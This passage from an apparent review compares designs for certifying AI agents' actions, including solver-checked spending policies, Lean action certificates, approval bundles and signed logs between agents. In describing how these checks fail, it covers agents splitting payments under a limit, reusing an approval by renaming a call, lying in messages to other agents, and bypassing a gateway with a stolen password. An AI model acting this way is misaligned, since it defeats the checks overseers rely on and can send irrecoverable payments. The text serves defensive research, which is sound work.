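A hand-written script has a large F but almost no cost per use, because each check takes only a few database reads. VeriCUA has a small F and a larger cost per use. Suppose, with invented prices, that a script takes an hour of an engineer's time at $60 and that tokens cost $1 per million. VeriCUA's 39,000 tokens then cost about 4 cents per run, so the script breaks even after roughly 1,500 runs of the same task. Cui and colleagues trained an agent on 6,000 tasks with only 16 attempts per task, far below that point. A benchmark that hundreds of teams use will exceed it.

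A certificate can hardly compete with either method in a test environment. Proving that the right booking exists would require a mathematical model of the booking software, while a query can find the booking directly. A cryptographic proof of the AI model's computation would cost 6.4 cents for a single response, at Solberg's prices, and would not show what happened to the database. Reading the state is the cheapest option when the overseer has access to it, knows what the correct result is, and can wait until after the run to discover a mistake. Benchmarks meet all three conditions because their designers built the system and chose the task, and a reset undoes any damage.

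Outside the benchmark, a customer whose agent books a flight sees only a confirmation page and cannot query the airline's database. Nobody has worked out in advance what the database should contain after this request. Other people are also changing the same records, so comparing the database before and after the run would mix their changes with the agent's.

A company whose agent works on the company's own database is in a better position. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that compares the changes someone approved with those that appear. This comparison reveals an unrequested action even when the agent has achieved its goal. With 500 changes, it took a median of 2.92 milliseconds. On remote systems, however, changes the agent has already made stay in place.

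A check on an irreversible action has to come before the action, so it delays the agent's work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that such a check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does. An agent that remembers a customer's address from two months ago can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. In their tests, choosing checks this way cost about a third less than a fixed policy with the same information. They also prove that if the check can be wrong, the agent should not act above a certain level of potential loss, even when the check confirms the address.

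## Certificates attached to an agent's actions

Restoring a database will not recover a payment that an agent has already sent. Several designs from 2026 therefore require a certificate before an agent's risky action can go ahead. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) describes the general scheme. The agent proposes an action, a separate certifier approves it, rejects it or refers it to a person, and an executor carries out only the actions the certifier has approved.

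### A transfer under a daily limit

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, tested such a scheme on an agent that could transfer money and ask to change its own daily limit. Let o be the total sent so far that day, ℓ the limit and p the agent's privilege level. The policy is

(o ≤ ℓ) ∧ (ℓ ≠ 500 ⇒ p ≥ 10)

The total o must not exceed the limit ℓ, and ℓ must stay at 500 unless the agent's privilege level p is at least 10. The agent starts the day with o = 0, ℓ = 500 and p = 1.

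Suppose it tries to send 600 in three transfers of 200. For each one, it supplies a short structured message giving the type of action and the amount. The system ignores any explanation the agent adds, and takes the total, the limit and the privilege level from its own records, which the agent cannot change. Before the third transfer the total is 400, so the new total o′ would have to satisfy

o′ = 400 + 200 and o′ ≤ 500

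The solver Z3 finds that this is impossible, and the system blocks the transfer. If the agent then asks to raise the limit to 1,000, the policy requires p ≥ 10, which contradicts p = 1, so the system blocks that request too.

Wu and colleagues derive the formula from the action itself, as the kernel did with packet filters, but they have the solver check it without a proof from the agent, because the arithmetic is so simple that a proof would save no work.

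The solver's test is also slightly weaker than a proof of safety, because it only checks whether the state, the action and the policy can all be true together. When the message fixes every number, this amounts to evaluating the policy. But if the message left out the amount, the solver could pick zero and approve the transfer. Wu and colleagues reject messages that do not fit a strict format, which should prevent this. A safer test would check that no possible value breaks the policy.

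In tests with five language models, the system blocked every attack and no legitimate transfer. A language model acting as judge was between 43% and 100% accurate, depending on which model drove the agent. A conventional access-control rule was only 50% accurate for four of the five, because it considered each action separately. A few lines of ordinary code that kept a running total would presumably have caught the split transfers too, so the test is better evidence for tracking earlier actions than for using a solver. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average and the judge about 15 seconds, but the first figure leaves out the rest of the system. Wu and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

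### Replay after the money has gone

If the third transfer had gone through, a replay of the log would have shown a total of 600 and revealed the mistake, but the recipient would already have had the money. Replay can still show who authorised the payment and which rule needs fixing before the next one. For this purpose, Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, store the agent's permissions, each decision and its effect, and the tool responses that a replay needs.

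Leaving aside the cost of wrongly blocked payments, a check before the action is worth its cost c if

c < qL

where q is the probability that the action is wrong in a way the check would catch, and L is the loss that nobody can recover. Suppose one payment in 10,000 breaks the limit and the average loss is $1,000. The check is then worth up to 10 cents per payment, far more than half a millisecond of computing costs.

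The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. In Rhodes and Kang's design, only one component, the effector, holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything, and it acts only with a signed permission from a gateway. Their validator confirms that no recorded effect follows a refusal. If an agent found another password, it could make a payment that never entered the record, and the validator would not detect it.

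Checking actions simultaneously can also let a violation through. If the total is 400 and the system checks two transfers of 100 at the same moment, each passes, but together they bring the total to 600. Rhodes and Kang therefore require a fixed order for changes to the same resource. In their prototype, which ran on a single machine, the whole procedure added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to a batch of concurrent tasks.

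### A Lean record for each step

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, writes action certificates in Lean. Each certificate contains the action and the states before and after it. It also contains proofs that the first state met a precondition, that the second met a postcondition, and that the action led from one to the other. Certificates for single steps combine into one for a whole task if each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. Nobody can prove the postcondition until the action has happened, so only checking the precondition before a payment can prevent a loss.

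Koomullil tested the preconditions on a GPT-5 agent that managed files in a sandbox. In an early trial, the agent refused over 95% of the malicious instructions planted in what it read, so the checker had few unsafe actions to catch. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The Lean-based system blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions, such as deletions, but with so small a sample the false-block rate could still be as high as about 39%.

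The target, set in advance, was to block 95% of the unsafe actions. Six got through. Five were deletions, which the rules allowed up to a cap of five, and the system blocked a sixth deletion. The other was a move of a recently changed file, which the rules allowed because Koomullil had left the file's age out of the conditions for moves. The Lean proof was still correct. It guarantees that every approved action meets the stated conditions, and these six did, although the tester had called them unsafe.

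Koomullil says rechecking a finished certificate takes few resources, but estimates that generating one takes roughly 5 to 20 times the resources of an unaudited model call in the heaviest settings. Koomullil did not measure this figure, which covers a wider family of certificates, including some that compare many rewordings of a question. Testing a few conditions on a file operation should take far fewer resources.

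Koomullil recommends the approach when the cost of errors per call is about ten times the cost of verification. That threshold is sufficient only if the cost of errors is averaged over all calls, including the correct ones. If a certificate costs 40 cents and one call in 1,000 contains an error it would catch, the certificate saves money only when such an error costs more than $400.

### Records of a decision to publish

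Many rules depend on what people have decided, such as whether a manager approved the release of a document. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) collects the evidence for such decisions in a bundle that stays the same across agent platforms. Publishing a file may be a typed command on one platform and a call to a software tool on another, but the bundle describes both in the same terms. It records whether the destination is public, whether the account belongs to the company or an individual, whether the data are sensitive and whether anyone can reverse the action.

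Suppose an agent tries to post a customer report on a public website. The system first decides whether to allow the action, simulate it, block it or ask a person. It then opens a record, stores the assumptions behind the decision, waits for any approval it needs and adds the outcome. A blocked action also gets a complete record, so a reviewer can later see why the action was blocked. On replay, the system recomputes the risk assessment and compares the policy with the stored copy, which reveals missing evidence or a changed policy.

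Some platforms report an action only after it has happened. In such cases, Wang's bundle marks the approval as "observe only" so that nobody mistakes it for a check that could have stopped the action. Such an action can still have a complete certificate, even though no one could have prevented it.

Wang tested the system on 96 cases, running 24 scenarios on each of four kinds of platform. The system made the intended decision every time, compared with 58% for fixed rules and 38% for a single risk score. Without the information about destinations and accounts, its accuracy fell to 87.5%. A decision took 0.35 milliseconds on average. The perfect score is weak evidence because the system's own developers wrote the 24 scenarios, and Wang withholds the scenarios and the exact thresholds. Even if all 24 were independent, the result would only support the conclusion that the error rate is below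 about 12%. The platforms supplied just over half of the expected receipts, mainly because some of them can only observe.

### A proof of the rule and a signature on the facts

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence that such bundles often combine. A proof establishes a result for every run that meets its premises, while a signature ties a statement to its issuer. For example, a proof can show that a $120 refund is within an approved maximum of $200, and a signature can show that the approval record came from the company's approval service, but neither shows that the shop owes the customer a refund.

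*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) uses both for messages between agents. Agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. A's own signature would not prove this, because A could sign a false claim, so a separate service called the signer holds all the keys and records every tool call in a log that A cannot write to. A attaches the relevant log records to its message, with a few hashes showing that they belong to the signed log.

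B checks the signatures and hashes without contacting anyone. It then compares the request with the terms Alice approved, which were order 81, at most $200 and a time limit of one hour. If A asks for $500, B rejects the message. B marks each factual claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed". A claim that rests only on A's own report is always unproven, so "the tests passed" counts as proven only if a separate program ran the tests and reported the result to the signer.

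Connecting a record to the right claim was the hard part. An early draft of the protocol identified an approved call by its name, which the agent chooses. An agent could have named a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", asked Alice to approve it, and then cited her approval for a refund. Ghosh now requires three linked records that show what Alice was asked to decide. Tests showed that a receiver could still accept her approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request.

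The final test used 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. B accepted ten of the lies, or 1.4%, rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as unproven. Google's Agent2Agent protocol does not check claims, so on its own it would have accepted all 712. Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. An earlier version of PCM had accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh used those results to repair it. The 1.4% therefore comes largely from messages that Ghosh had already used to improve the design, and B might accept new kinds of lie more often.

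All ten accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. In five, a set of tests had passed but failed again after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited a version of a file that it had later overwritten. PCM therefore missed its target of accepting no lies. It also missed another of its four targets, proving at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 97.4%, because it treated two web requests as failures when the site had answered "page not found", although the agent had truthfully claimed only to have reached the site.

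A certificate can save the receiver a lot of work here, because checking a message takes about a millisecond, while rerunning a set of tests might take a minute. The sender waits about a second for the signed log to include the new record, and a message with one claim grows to between 4 and 6 kilobytes. But rerunning the tests would have exposed the five outdated passes. A receiver can reduce the risk of accepting outdated results by refusing old evidence, or remove it for files by comparing the recorded hash with the hash of the file it holds.

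The four main designs leave different things to trust:

| Design | The certificate | What one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A formula that a solver finds consistent with the policy | The policy, the translation of the message into a formula, the stored totals and the solver |
| Koomullil | A Lean record of the conditions before and after an action | Lean's kernel, the choice of conditions, the recorded states and the program that acts |
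| Wang | A bundle of approvals, receipts and data for replay | The approvers, the platforms that issue receipts and the service that keeps the bundle |
| Ghosh | Signed log records attached to a message | The signer and its key, the programs that run the tools and the approvers |

Anyone with the same facts can recheck the first two kinds of certificate. The last two are only as trustworthy as the people and services that made the records. In PCM, someone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and log records together. Secure hardware or a SNARG could show that the right checking program ran, but the program would still start from the same facts.

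None of the four has a long record of use. Ghosh's is the easiest to examine because its code, benchmark and two separately written checkers are public, but it is still version 0.1. Koomullil has compiled the action certificate in Lean, but not yet the summary card meant to accompany each response.

### Payments that satisfy the policy and are still wrong

The policy in Wu and colleagues' test does not mention the recipient, so a transfer of 200 to a fraudster satisfies it as well as one to a real supplier. A company could add a list of approved accounts, but no short formula can determine whether an invoice is genuine or a price is fair. Much of what matters about an action is similarly hard to express in a short formula, and even a good formula gives the wrong answer if its inputs are false.

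Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves that an agent's actions break no written rule, not that they are safe. Liu Yanglet and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful or incomplete policy can certify harmful actions. Their safety theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. If the certifier approves only what the policy permits, and the executor does only what the certifier approves, then the policy permits every executed action.

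They also give a formula for the share of proposed actions that the system will certify:

y = 1 − g − m + u

Here g is the share of proposals that the policy forbids, m is the share that the policy permits but the certifier fails to approve, and u is the share that the policy forbids but the certifier approves. Suppose g and m are both 5% and u is 0.2%. The system then certifies 90.2% of proposals, and about one certified action in 450 breaks the policy. A sound certifier reduces u to zero. The payment to the fraudster would still go through, because it is a permitted action under the formula.

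One reply is to use certificates only where the rules are few and clear. Wu and colleagues consider their method better suited to a short list of absolute limits than to broad business judgements. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose six levels of scrutiny, from simple logging for actions with no outside effect to external or regulatory review for the most serious. If the evidence for a risky action is incomplete, the certifier refers it to a person. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, so it is unknown how often actions would be referred.

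To guard against false facts, the designers take as little information as possible from the agent. Wu and colleagues read the running total from protected records, and Ghosh accepts only records that the agent could not have written. Liu Yanglet and colleagues also propose tying each approval to a hash of the exact payment, with an expiry time. If the agent changed the recipient's account after a manager had approved the payment, the approval would no longer match the payment. This stops an agent from misreporting what the manager saw, but it doesn't help if a forged invoice deceived the manager.

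Koomullil instead has each certificate list the assumptions that Lean cannot check. Five of them are lasting judgements by people or models, such as whether a document supports a claim. A reader who does not trust one of these judgements can reject every certificate that depends on it. Listing these judgements is better than hiding them inside a confidence score, but finding out how often they are wrong still takes ordinary testing.

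These replies are convincing for spending limits, approvals and the order of events. But they mostly leave a person to judge whether an invoice is genuine, and that person's time costs far more than the computing. Wang's system sent 29% of its test cases to human review. At two minutes per review and $60 an hour, review would cost about 58 cents per proposed action, averaged over all proposed actions. Wang's cases include many risky actions, so the share sent to review should be lower in ordinary work. A company that would otherwise have someone review every action, at $2 each, would still save about $1.42 per action, as long as the system correctly identifies which ones need human review.
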